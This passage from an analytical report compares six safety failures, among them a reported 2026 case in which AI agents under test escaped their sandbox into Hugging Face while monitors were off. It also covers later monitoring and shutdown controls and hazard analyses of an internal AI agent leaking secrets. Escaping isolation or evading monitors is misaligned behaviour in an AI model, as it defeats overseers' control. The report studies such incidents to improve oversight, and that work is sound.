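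OpenAI's framework gives this reading some support. Its example safeguards against a misaligned model already included limits on internet access and a second AI that supervises agents. Applying these to the July tests might have prevented the break-in without any change in the rules. The harm was also tiny compared with the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that the framework exists to prevent. Anthropic attributed its own cases to configuration mistakes.

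OpenAI, too, has resisted the idea that the incident alone exposed a flaw in its rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company described its new measures as part of a broader tightening as models grow more capable, not just a reaction to the breach.

Treating the incident as a security failure explains well how the agents got out, but not why OpenAI had left its monitors off. The framework listed monitoring as an example of a safeguard but did not clearly require it for tests. OpenAI made it compulsory for tests after the incident, which suggests that the earlier rules had not been enough. The September incident supports the same conclusion, because the isolation failed again but this time OpenAI knew within minutes.

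The two readings are compatible. A software flaw let the agents out of the sandbox, and a gap in the rules let them continue for days. Fixing the flaw would have closed only one way out.

### Was this a neglected pathway?

OpenAI had described the general danger in its own framework in April 2025. That month, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a report on the risks of internal deployment, so the pathway was knowable.

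The risk of running these tests unmonitored would count as accepted if somebody with authority had weighed it against the cost of monitoring before July. OpenAI has published no such comparison. Pachocki's explanation, given after the event, describes a mistaken assumption rather than a decision to take a known risk. On the public evidence, "neglected" is the better word, but internal documents, such as an old email discussing the cost of monitors, could reopen the question.

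OpenAI was monitoring most of its employees' coding agents and many of its training runs, so it had not neglected the danger of models inside the company as broadly as critics of internal deployment sometimes imply. But it was not monitoring its tests of dangerous abilities, in which it had also lowered the model's other safeguards.

The evidence that OpenAI concentrated on public release comes mostly from the text of its rules and from the difference in safeguards that the company measured afterwards. No published budget shows how much it spent on protecting each stage, so the evidence is weaker here than for Texas City, where figures for maintenance and bonuses exist.

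### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first responded by slowing down. By 18 August it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is adjusted according to how well it does. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run. After the September incident it stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a later OpenAI post.

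Monitoring is now mandatory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing, and whenever a model of the newer, stronger Astra class uses tools for any purpose. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The new monitors add roughly 20% to the computing power that a run needs. If that comes on top of the run's own needs, the monitors use a sixth of the total (20 units in every 120), not the fifth that The Next Web describes. This is a substantial amount for a company short of computing power. It also roughly indicates how much OpenAI saved by leaving its monitors off in July, although those older, simpler monitors would probably have used less, and tests are likely to be a small part of all its computing.

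In November OpenAI added a way to stop runs quickly. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central service called Control Room, from which every research job needs permission before it can get output from a model. Once a monitor or a person orders a stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. If the service fails, all requests are refused. Any research job that uses agents also needs an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the work is safe enough to go ahead.

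OpenAI also agreed to let four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, examine its unreleased models and internal systems. METR will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to ITPro, the arrangement also helps OpenAI meet its commitments under a White House agreement, so the company did not act entirely on its own initiative.

### The missing rewrite

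On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. The *Financial Times* had reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which was responsible for the framework. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

In the 2025 text of its framework, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but no new version appears to have come out by early December 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework, making it the first model to receive that rating. On 5 November, OpenAI gave the same rating to a hacking model offered only to vetted customers, as CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

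The new rules on testing have appeared in separate posts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and mentions that a framework to turn these practices into rules is in preparation.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. Training takes place without live internet access, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the isolation. The company now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

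These posts address the gap that the July tests exposed, because they describe specific protections for research and testing. But a company can drop a practice described in a blog post more quietly than a commitment in its main safety document. Until OpenAI publishes the new framework, outsiders cannot tell which practices are binding or who inside the company could waive them.

OpenAI has also proposed that the whole industry change when it checks for safety. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Under such a scheme, a model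 like the one that broke into Hugging Face would face a check even if its developer never meant to release it.

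## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The six cases come from four industries and span 1979 to 2026. For each case, the table gives the earliest known document that described the open pathway at least in general terms.

| Case | Guarded pathway | Open pathway | Earliest written warning | Years before the event | Who held the warning | Why it changed little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
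| US aviation, 2001 | Bombs in baggage | Hijackers who wanted to die | FAA security office, March 1998 | 3½ | FAA intelligence analysts | They judged it unlikely and had no sign of a specific plot |
| Cockpit doors, 2015 | Attackers breaking in from the cabin | A pilot who locks out his colleague | Reports on the Mozambican crash, December 2013 | 1¼ | Namibian investigators and Mozambican officials | Motive unclear; recommendations came only in 2016 |
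| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | Shaking from earthquakes | A tsunami higher than the seawalls | Government earthquake assessment, 2002 | 9 | Government researchers, and from 2008 TEPCO itself | TEPCO doubted the model and asked for a long review; the regulator demanded nothing |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A break of the largest pipe | A small leak that the crew misread | Reactor Safety Study, October 1975 | 3½ | The NRC, and from 1977 the manufacturer's engineers | Licensing had no place for the finding; the engineers' proposal waited for an answer |
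| Texas City, 2005 | Injuries to single workers | An overfilled tower and a drum with no flare | Amoco's plan to remove such drums, 1991 | 14 | The refinery's owners | Cost |
| OpenAI's tests, 2026 | Misuse of released models | A model that breaks out during testing | OpenAI's framework and an Apollo Research report, April 2025 | 1¼ | OpenAI staff and outside researchers | OpenAI underestimated the model, and its rules did not clearly cover tests |

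These dates depend on how broadly one defines a pathway. Pilots had deliberately crashed airliners since at least 1982, which would make the cockpit-door warning 33 years old. A narrower definition shortens most of the gaps between warning and disaster. Documents describing something close to the actual sequence of events appeared three years before Fukushima, 16 months before Three Mile Island and about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. At Texas City, a tower in the same unit had overfilled 11 years earlier. The FAA never had a document that described the 11 September plot.

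Even the short gaps left time for a simple measure. Babcock and Wilcox could have written to its customers within 16 months, and OpenAI could have switched on monitors it already had within six weeks. Lack of time was not the main obstacle. It is harder to say how many other equally good warnings these people would also have had to act on.

### Features that recur

In three of the six cases, the most specific warning came from people who could not change the safeguards themselves. The FAA's analysts discussed suicide hijackings, but the agency's planning documents did not list them as a threat. The investigators of the Mozambican crash could only make recommendations, and Babcock and Wilcox's engineers needed other departments to send their proposal to the plants. OpenAI is probably a fourth case, because the team that saw agents exchanging messages in May did not handle the crash the agents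 caused in July. But at Fukushima and Texas City, the warnings reached people who could have acted. TEPCO owned the plant and had made the 2008 calculation itself, and BP executives in London had seen the studies of the refinery and controlled its budget.

Routine checks missed the open pathway in all six cases. FAA inspectors did not test checkpoints with short knives, the simulator for Three Mile Island's operators could not show a full pressuriser with falling pressure, and three hazard studies at Texas City overlooked the danger of an overfilled tower. This pattern is useful because anyone can read a checklist for gaps before an accident, though it is almost a truism, since regular checks make a pathway less likely to stay open.

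Protection was a response to the last disaster in only three cases. Bombings in the 1980s led to explosives detectors, the hijackings of 2001 led to armoured doors, and an earthquake at another TEPCO plant in 2007 led to stronger earthquake protection. But no large pipe had broken in an American reactor when the government wrote its rules, and OpenAI's framework deals with catastrophes that have not happened. Texas City's injury programme responded to frequent small accidents.

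Learning from a disaster goes wrong when a programme guards only against a repeat of the same event. The French regulator did better after the flood at Blayais, when it re-examined every plant. New information can also seem to confirm an old assumption. In 1999, FAA analysts dismissed suicide hijacking partly because it would leave nobody to negotiate the release of prisoners. The 9/11 Commission describes reports in late May 2001 of a possible plot to take American hostages and exchange them for prisoners. The FAA then warned airlines about hijackings to free jailed terrorists.

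Officials or managers treated quiet years as success in two cases. American officials pointed to the absence of hijackings, and BP's managers to falling injury rates. The Fukushima estimates involved a related error, because the engineers assumed that a stretch of sea with no great earthquake on record would not produce one. If such an earthquake happens on average once in a thousand years, the chance that 400 years of records contain none is about 67%. The other three cases show little sign of this reasoning.

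### Differences that change the remedy

Only the aviation case involves an attacker who studied the defences and chose a way around them. An earthquake is no more likely to strike a plant because it is weak. Likewise, the NRC could publish its finding that small leaks were the greater danger without making them more likely, whereas a published list of weak checkpoints helps hijackers. Past frequencies are also a better guide to natural hazards and equipment failures than to attacks, because attackers can change their aims.

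Closing one of an attacker's pathways may also achieve less than it seems. In *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its final report, the 9/11 Commission doubts that stopping the two hijackers known to the CIA at the border would have prevented the attacks. Al Qaeda had already adapted when other operatives failed to get into the country, and neither of these two was a pilot.

The agents in OpenAI's tests fall in between. They tried many ways out of their environment and shared what worked, so a single fixed barrier was a poor defence. But there is no evidence that OpenAI's safeguards on its public products pushed them towards Hugging Face, so this was not displacement.

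The cases also differ in whether the protection did harm. Explosives detectors, research on large pipe breaks and training against falls did little about the open pathway, but they did not make it much worse. In those cases, the solution is to keep the existing protection and add some elsewhere. But the cockpit door kept out the one person who could have saved the aircraft, and at Fukushima, measures against shaking left the emergency power more exposed to the flood. In both of these cases, more protection of the same kind could have increased the total risk.

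Some gaps were also deliberate, such as the FAA's decision to allow short knives and, after Germanwings, the BEA's decision to leave the cockpit door lock as it was. For most of the other gaps, nobody has found a written comparison of the risk with the cost of reducing it. Officials who have already weighed a danger are unlikely to be persuaded by hearing the same warning again, but new evidence might persuade them, as it did when EASA returned to recommending two people in the cockpit in 2026. Where nobody has weighed the danger, the first step is to get somebody with authority to do so.

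### How knowing the outcome changes judgement

All of these comparisons start from a known disaster, and knowing the outcome affects how people read the earlier documents. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, reprinted from 1975) describes three experiments on this effect.

In the first, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on one of four real events, such as the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four also read a sentence that named one outcome as the true one, so three of those four groups received false information. The table gives the average estimates for the war, with 20 students in each group.

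| Outcome | Estimate by students who read only the passage | Estimate by students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff's six versions of this experiment gave 24 such comparisons. The reported outcome looked more likely in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The less likely an outcome had seemed, the more the report of it changed the odds people gave it.

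The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who knew no outcome rated it 4.28, those told that the British had won rated it 5.78, and those told that the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11.

Fischhoff acknowledged that learning that something happened can be a good reason to think it was more likely than it had seemed. In his second experiment, he therefore asked 80 students to ignore the outcome and answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who had never heard it. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and the difference was 8.7 points.

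Later attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists three. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found a clear effect, but the others, from 2024 and 2025, did not. Still, Fischhoff's own retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers have found the bias in many experiments and real-world settings. It adds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct what they knew at the time might.

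Relying on dated documents guards against faulty memory, but hindsight still affects which documents seem relevant. Bert Dunn's memo about the injection pumps stands out from thousands of other papers partly because a valve later stuck open. Similarly, the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 now looks like a possible warning about cockpit doors, but in 2014 it was unexplained and there were many theories about it. The inquiry had not ruled out sabotage by a pilot when the Germanwings aircraft crashed a year later, as FlightGlobal noted.

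Somebody who searches backwards from a disaster can also keep going until a warning turns up. The 9/11 Commission's account offers several that are older or more striking than the one in the table:

- In early 1995 one of the Manila bomb plotters told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters.
- In August 1998 American intelligence agencies heard that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. They could not corroborate the report.
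- Before the attacks, American air defence planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon. They dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea.

The Libyan report was right about the target but wrong about the attackers. Without the events of 2001, it would be forgotten, like many other rumours. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, told the Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been hard to pick out, because there were probably hundreds of thousands of warnings about terrorist threats.

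### The swine flu programme of 1976

Acting on a written warning can also do harm. In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught flu, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed at least 40 million people. Blood tests later indicated that more than 200 recruits had caught it. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) attributes the alarm to the severity of the 1918 pandemic and to evidence that pandemics came in cycles, so a past disaster shaped the response in this case too.

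*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is the fullest insider account. David Sencer directed the US Center for Disease Control (CDC) and recommended the programme, so he had a reputation to defend. In March an advisory committee noted that nobody under 50 had antibodies to the virus and that, for once, there was time to make a vaccine before the next flu season. The decision was urgent because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters.

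In a memo to his department, Sencer set out four options and argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford agreed and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. Officials had compared the danger with the cost of protection in writing and then acted, which did not happen in most of the six cases.

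The pandemic never came. Over 40 million people received the vaccine in about ten weeks. Doctors then began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis, in vaccinated people. The government stopped the programme on 16 December. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, count 107 reported cases by mid-December, including six deaths, although some cases would have occurred anyway. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies roughly 450 extra cases among 45 million people. Later research on flu vaccines and the syndrome has produced results ranging from no proven link to one extra case per million.

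The programme led to more than 4,100 lawsuits. Hansen and Tickner's figures suggest a total cost of a little over $220 million, including compensation and legal costs. Sencer lost his job.

The vaccination programme's bad result does not show that it was a bad bet. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States about $3.9 billion and 33,000 lives. If the vaccine could have prevented all the damage from a pandemic of that size, $135 million was worth spending as long as the chance of one was above about 3.5%. At the eventual cost of $220 million, the threshold rises to almost 6%. Both thresholds double if the vaccine would have prevented only half the damage. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was not obviously wrong, even in hindsight.

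However, one committee member suggested a less drastic option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until the virus spread. Sencer and others rejected this because distribution would take too long. Edwin Kilbourne, whose laboratory developed the virus strain used in the vaccine, still defended that view decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. But no more cases appeared outside Fort Dix, and Hansen and Tickner describe a British study in which six volunteers received the virus and four had minor symptoms. This evidence was a good reason to wait. Officials could have made the vaccine and decided later whether to use it, without exposing people in the meantime to any harm it might do.

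### The missing count of warnings

Each case had to meet three tests to be included, so the fact that they all meet them is not a finding. The other features they share may be just as common in programmes where nothing went wrong.

Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 written warnings and ten come true, all of them held by people who could not change the rules. If such people also held 900 of the 990 warnings that came to nothing, a warning they held had a 1.1% chance of coming true, hardly more than the 1% average. If they held only 200 of the 990, the chance was 4.8%, and managers would have good reason to look at their warnings first. The six cases cannot show which situation is more realistic. Most people in a large organisation do not set the rules, so the first is quite possible.

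A fair test would need to:

1. collect warnings when people write them, using a fixed definition of a warning
2. record who received each one and what they did about it
3. follow all of them for long enough to see what happened
4. have people who do not know the outcomes judge the features of each warning

The last requirement addresses Fischhoff's result about relevance. The third is the hardest to meet. Ten years without a flood do not disprove a warning about a flood that comes once in a thousand years. A warning may also fail to come true because somebody strengthened the protection in time, as at the Tokai plant.

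Weather services come close to meeting these requirements because each tornado warning covers a definite place and time, so they can count the warnings that no tornado followed. None of the fields in the six cases seems to have such a count. American power companies have to report incidents to the NRC whether or not they have consequences, but those reports do not include internal memos like Dunn's. No published study seems to show how many of the threat reports received by the FAA's intelligence unit proved correct.

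Hansen and Tickner's work, in the second volume of a European Environment Agency study of early warnings, is the closest equivalent in public health and the environment. The first volume covered only warnings that officials had ignored; its editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precautions but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner therefore collected 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms. Only four met their definition of a false alarm: swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the science on another third was still unsettled.

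The study concluded that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. Its count doesn't support such a broad claim, because it shows that critics often used the term "false alarm" too loosely, but not what share of all warnings prove false. The study counted an alarm as false only if it had led to regulation and there was high confidence that the danger was not real. This excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which large studies have contradicted, because no government restricted the vaccine. Safety managers also have to deal with warnings that never lead to a rule.

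Without a full count, the best evidence comes from organisations that faced the same hazard with similar information but responded differently. The owners of Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi are one such pair, and the French and Japanese officials who knew about the flood at Blayais are another. These pairs show that people at the time could have acted differently, which we could not tell from hindsight alone. But such pairs are few, and they are easier to notice after a disaster.

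## Methods for finding an open pathway before an accident

Managers who wait for warnings cannot reliably tell which ones matter. They can also search for open pathways deliberately, using methods that engineers, regulators and security services have developed. Five of these methods are relevant to the six cases, and they differ mainly in what the searcher must already know.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

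The Reactor Safety Study used probabilistic risk assessment to rank small leaks above large ones as a source of risk. In this method, analysts list the ways an accident could happen, estimate how likely each step is, and combine the estimates. To build a fault tree, one of their tools, they write the unwanted event at the top, ask what could cause it, and repeat the question for each cause until they reach failures common enough to have known rates. If an event needs all of its causes, they multiply the probabilities. If any one cause is enough, they add the probabilities, which is close to correct when they are small.

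Suppose a coastal plant needs electricity to cool its reactor. It has a grid connection and two diesel generators that share a fuel tank.

- The plant loses all power: 0.1 × 0.0125 = 0.00125 a year (needs both causes)
  - The grid fails: 0.1 a year
  - Neither diesel runs: 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.0125 (either cause is enough)
    - Both diesels break down separately: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025
    - Dirty fuel from the shared tank stops both: 0.01

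On these figures, the plant loses all power about once in 800 years, and the shared tank accounts for 80% of the risk. Adding a third diesel on the same tank would reduce the risk by less than 20%, whereas giving each diesel its own tank would reduce it by 80%. Without the tree, the owners might well have bought the third diesel.

Now suppose that a flood big enough to cut the grid and ruin both diesels comes once in 500 years. If nobody puts it on the tree, it adds nothing to the total, and the sums still look complete. The owners build the second tank and announce that the plant will lose power only once in 4,000 years. With the flood included, the tank has reduced the risk of losing power from about once in 310 years to once in 440.

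Real models have gaps like this. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the agency's own models of American plants did not all include earthquakes until December 2017, or high winds until 2020. In mid-2024 most still left out fires or floods that start inside the plant. NRC staff estimate the missing risks by judgement, sometimes using studies that the plants' owners did in the mid-1990s. Fire can be a serious hazard. In 1975 an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cables, and the fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling. The NRC later put the chance that this would end in core damage at 40%, its highest figure for any American event since 1971 apart from Three Mile Island, where the core did melt.

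The method works best for pumps, valves and other equipment that has failed often enough to count. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered using it for the risk of an AI company losing control of its own models, and decided against it. There is no agreed way to divide that pathway into steps, there is no past catastrophe to count, and tests of whether a model is inclined to misbehave are too immature to supply the numbers. Applying the method to suicide hijackings in 2001 would have met much the same problems.

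One objection to fault trees is that they trace an accident back to parts that failed, but some accidents happen while every part is working. On the Germanwings flight, the cockpit door's lock, keypad and override switch all worked as designed.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, starts from commands instead of parts. A controller is anyone or anything that gives commands, such as a pilot, a manager or a computer program. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four steps:

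1. Name the losses that people want to prevent, and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what can give commands to whom and what information comes back.
3. Ask of each command how it could be unsafe.
4. Ask why each unsafe command might happen. The reason could be a broken part, a false belief, conflicting goals or a lack of authority.

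The third step always uses the same four questions. For the switch that refuses entry to the cockpit, the answers might be these.

| Could it be unsafe if the pilot... | Answer |
|---|---|
| does not use it? | A hijacker who knows the emergency code gets in |
| uses it when he should not? | A pilot locks out his colleague |
| uses it at the wrong time? | The door has already opened |
| uses it for too long? | The door stays locked after the crew need to get in |

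Two of the four answers describe what happened on the Germanwings flight. Anyone who has heard of the crash can fill in this table, so it does not prove that the designers would have done so before it happened. But the second question requires an analyst to consider misuse by the person who controls the switch, which the authorities never fully did.

Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that helps with research inside the company that built it. The agent can read sensitive code, and nobody knows whether it can be trusted. Other researchers had already sketched an argument that such an arrangement could be safe. Mylius listed 18 hazards and followed up one, the agent leaking the company's secrets.

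In Mylius's diagram, the security team that guards against the agent can order it to be shut down. He asked how this order could come too late and found causes inside the organisation. Staff might feel pressure to finish valuable research and carry on with closer monitoring instead. The security team might lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research managers resist. Whoever decides might also underestimate the damage from a leak. Mylius concluded that the earlier argument would be stronger if it dealt with factors like these.

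This is weak evidence for comparing methods, because the earlier argument was a sketch that did not try to cover everything, and Mylius ran no other method on the same scenario. He accepts that another systematic method might find the same causes, and an experienced security manager might think of commercial pressure without drawing a diagram. STPA's advantage is that the analyst asks the question about every command, including those that nobody had doubted.

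Mylius also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. According to Google's account, finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. One of the account's two authors also co-wrote the STPA handbook, and hindsight bias may have inflated the estimate because the incidents had already happened.

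Carlucci and colleagues published their analysis in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company built from real companies' published rules, laws and research. They found four duties that no named person or team was responsible for, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting the use of a model. The published rules also named somebody who could widen a model's use but nobody who could narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues note that real companies may have assigned these duties without saying so.

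One of their eight hazards is that a company's safeguards fall short of what its model can do. OpenAI left its monitors off in the July tests, and its chief scientist later gave much the same explanation for this. However, the imaginary company monitored its agents' work extensively, because the published material suggested that real companies did. Somebody inside OpenAI could have noticed that the monitors were off, but outsiders working from documents could not.

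STPA gives no probabilities, so it can produce a long list of risks without showing which is the greatest. At Fukushima it would probably have shown that a flood could disable the diesel generators, but TEPCO's engineers could have seen that on a drawing, and their dispute was about how high the water could get.

### Tracking precursors

The Lewis group, which reviewed the Reactor Safety Study in 1978, advised the NRC to use the study's methods to analyse precursors as they occurred. After Three Mile Island the agency set up a programme to do this. A government laboratory in Idaho checks the power companies' incident reports against a list of warning signs, such as a lost power supply or a relief valve that failed. NRC analysts then study the reports that remain after this screening.

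The analysts score an event using the agency's model of the plant. They mark whatever failed as failed and calculate the chance that everything else would have failed too. At the invented coastal plant, a night when the grid failed would score 0.0125, the chance that neither diesel runs. If one diesel was already broken that night, the score would be about 0.06. They also score weaknesses that caused no trouble. If a diesel was broken for three months and nobody noticed, the extra risk in those months would be about 0.0012.

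Real plants score far lower. The NRC normally counts an event or weakness as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million. It reports those that score at least one in a thousand to Congress as significant precursors. The precursor threshold for an event that shuts a reactor down is higher at plants where an ordinary loss of cooling equipment would already score more than one in a million.

Under this rule, an event can count as a precursor while a higher-scoring event at another plant does not. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana took 41 minutes to put out and scored six in a million, but it was not a precursor because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million. Four months later a power cut at the South Texas plant scored four in a million and did count. The rule helps analysts ignore routine shutdowns, but it also means that an event must score higher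 to count at a plant that copes less well with ordinary trouble.

The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives the results for 2015–2024. The laboratory screened out 141 of the 165 reports in 2024. The NRC counted nine of the remaining 24 as precursors and found a tenth through an inspection. The decade's total of 74 precursors was the lowest for any ten-year period up to then. Two of them, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Failures of emergency diesels increased, however, with 16 precursors in three years, equal to the record.

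Hunter concludes that American oversight was still effective, because no group of precursors showed a statistically significant increase. This inference is reasonable but not strong. With about seven precursors a year, the tests would detect only a large change, and a count of events is a poor measure of risk when two events account for most of it.

The NRC has also scored the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, long after it happened, at one in a thousand. Ten other events between that incident and the accident at Three Mile Island also reached the significant level, and eight of them scored higher, so anyone working down the list by score would not have started with Davis-Besse. The incident mattered because crews at other plants had learned the same wrong response, which a score for one plant does not measure.

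Once operators had learned the lesson, they applied it. In February 1980 a relief valve stuck open at the Crystal River plant in Florida while about 70% of one set of instruments was dead or inaccurate. The operator decided he knew too little to justify stopping the injection pumps, so he left them running. About 160,000 litres of reactor water spilled onto the floor of the containment building, but the core survived.

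The programme covers only American events, so a Japanese equivalent covering only Japanese events would not have included the flood at Blayais. Its scores come from the plant models, so they leave out any hazard that is not in a model unless an analyst adds it.

### Covert tests and the attacker's point of view

If the danger comes from people, a safety programme can employ staff to attack its own defences. The FAA set up such a group, the Red Team, in 1990 after the Lockerbie bombing. Its four to eight members travelled to airports at home and abroad and tried to beat the security there. The Office of Special Counsel (2003), a federal agency that handles disclosures by government whistleblowers, described the group in a letter to President Bush after one of the Red Team's leaders, Bogdan Dzakovic, filed a complaint.

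The FAA's field offices ran their own tests, under rules meant to be fair to the airlines. Inspectors put a fake bomb in an uncluttered bag, where the X-ray operator could easily see it. The Red Team hid its fake bombs among other objects, as a terrorist would. In 1996 the team planned 60 attempts to get fake bombs through the X-ray screening of checked bags in Frankfurt. The screeners missed the first 13. The FAA paused the tests so that the airlines could improve, and the screeners then missed the next 18.

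*Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic* (2003), his testimony to the 9/11 Commission, reports similar results at American checkpoints in 1998. A field office found that screeners caught 90% of test objects, but the Red Team found that they caught about 10%. These are Dzakovic's own figures, and he was in dispute with his employer. However, the Department of Transportation's inspector general, who investigated his complaint, confirmed that the team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence.

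The inspector general found that FAA headquarters received the team's reports but did not track whether anyone corrected the faults. Headquarters sent airlines letters of correction without routinely copying them to the field offices that were supposed to follow up. The inspector general concluded that managers had grossly mismanaged the programme and endangered the public, but did not confirm Dzakovic's allegation that they had deliberately hidden the results.

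The evidence for Dzakovic's suspicion is mixed. In August 1999 his manager told the team to give local FAA staff advance notice of tests on the new explosives detectors. The manager said this would save money because the team often arrived to find the machines out of service. According to Dzakovic, the next two airports passed every test, and results dropped again once he stopped giving notice. However, the inspector general contradicted his claim that nobody acted on the Frankfurt tests, finding that FAA staff had used X-ray images of the fake bombs to train screeners there.

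The inspector general also explained that FAA managers had ordered the Frankfurt tests expecting bad results, which they wanted to show Congress as evidence that better explosives detectors needed funding. The tests served that purpose, since the detectors were later in use, but the added money went to the pathway that already had priority.

Tests of this kind show whether a barrier stops what it is supposed to stop. The Red Team checked bag matching, baggage X-rays, checkpoints and explosives detectors. The rules allowed short knives, so letting one through did not count as a failure. To find the hijackers' pathway, a planner would have had to start with the attacker's aim and ask how a few people willing to die could take over an aircraft with objects they could legally carry. The FAA's analysts had considered the aim, but nobody seems to have worked through the rest of the plan.

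OpenAI made a related mistake in July 2026. Its tests measured how well the models could attack computer systems, but nobody had adequately tested whether the same models could attack the test environment.

### Stress tests that assume the barrier has failed

In May 2011, two months after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, the European Commission and Europe's nuclear regulators agreed on stress tests for the continent's plants. Fifteen EU countries took part, along with Switzerland and Ukraine. Plant owners had until the end of October to report, national regulators checked the reports, and teams from other countries reviewed the regulators' work by April 2012.

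The owners had to answer three sets of questions:

1. How severe would an earthquake, flood or storm have to be before the plant lost its essential safety functions?
2. If the plant lost all its power, its access to cooling water, or both, how long would it be until the fuel was damaged?
3. If the fuel began to melt, what could the staff still do?

In the stress tests, operators had to assume that the lines of defence failed one after another, however unlikely that was. This avoids the kind of dispute over a model that delayed TEPCO. A stress test would have required the company to say what would happen if water came over the wall, whatever the model predicted.

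The European Commission reported in October 2012 that no reactor needed to close but nearly all needed improvements. At four reactors in two countries, operators would have had less than an hour to restore cooling after losing all power or cooling water. At 62 of the 145 reactors examined, the flood calculations did not meet current standards, and at 81 the emergency equipment was not stored where it would survive a disaster.

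In France, the state-controlled power company EDF added a protected diesel generator at each reactor and set up a force that can bring pumps and generators to any French plant within 24 hours. The Tihange plant in Belgium, which had been protected only against a flood expected once in about 400 years, built a wall to protect against a much larger flood.

The Commission estimated that the improvements would cost €10 billion to €25 billion in total, roughly 14% to 36% of the $90 billion at which the Tokyo District Court valued TEPCO's losses. If avoiding such losses were the only benefit, the work would have to lower the chance of one such accident in Europe by about 14 to 36 percentage points to pay for itself. The true threshold is lower, because the court counted only the company's losses, but it is still high for reactors that regulators considered safe enough to run. A stress test shows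 what would happen if a barrier failed, but deciding which improvements are worth buying also requires an estimate of how likely that failure is.

### Which cases each method could have caught

| Method | Best chance | Poor chance |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Three Mile Island, where it did rank small leaks first; Texas City, where computer records would have supplied the rates | The 2001 hijackings and OpenAI's tests, which had no past rates to use |
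| STPA | Cockpit doors, Three Mile Island, Texas City | Fukushima, where the dispute was about the height of a wave |
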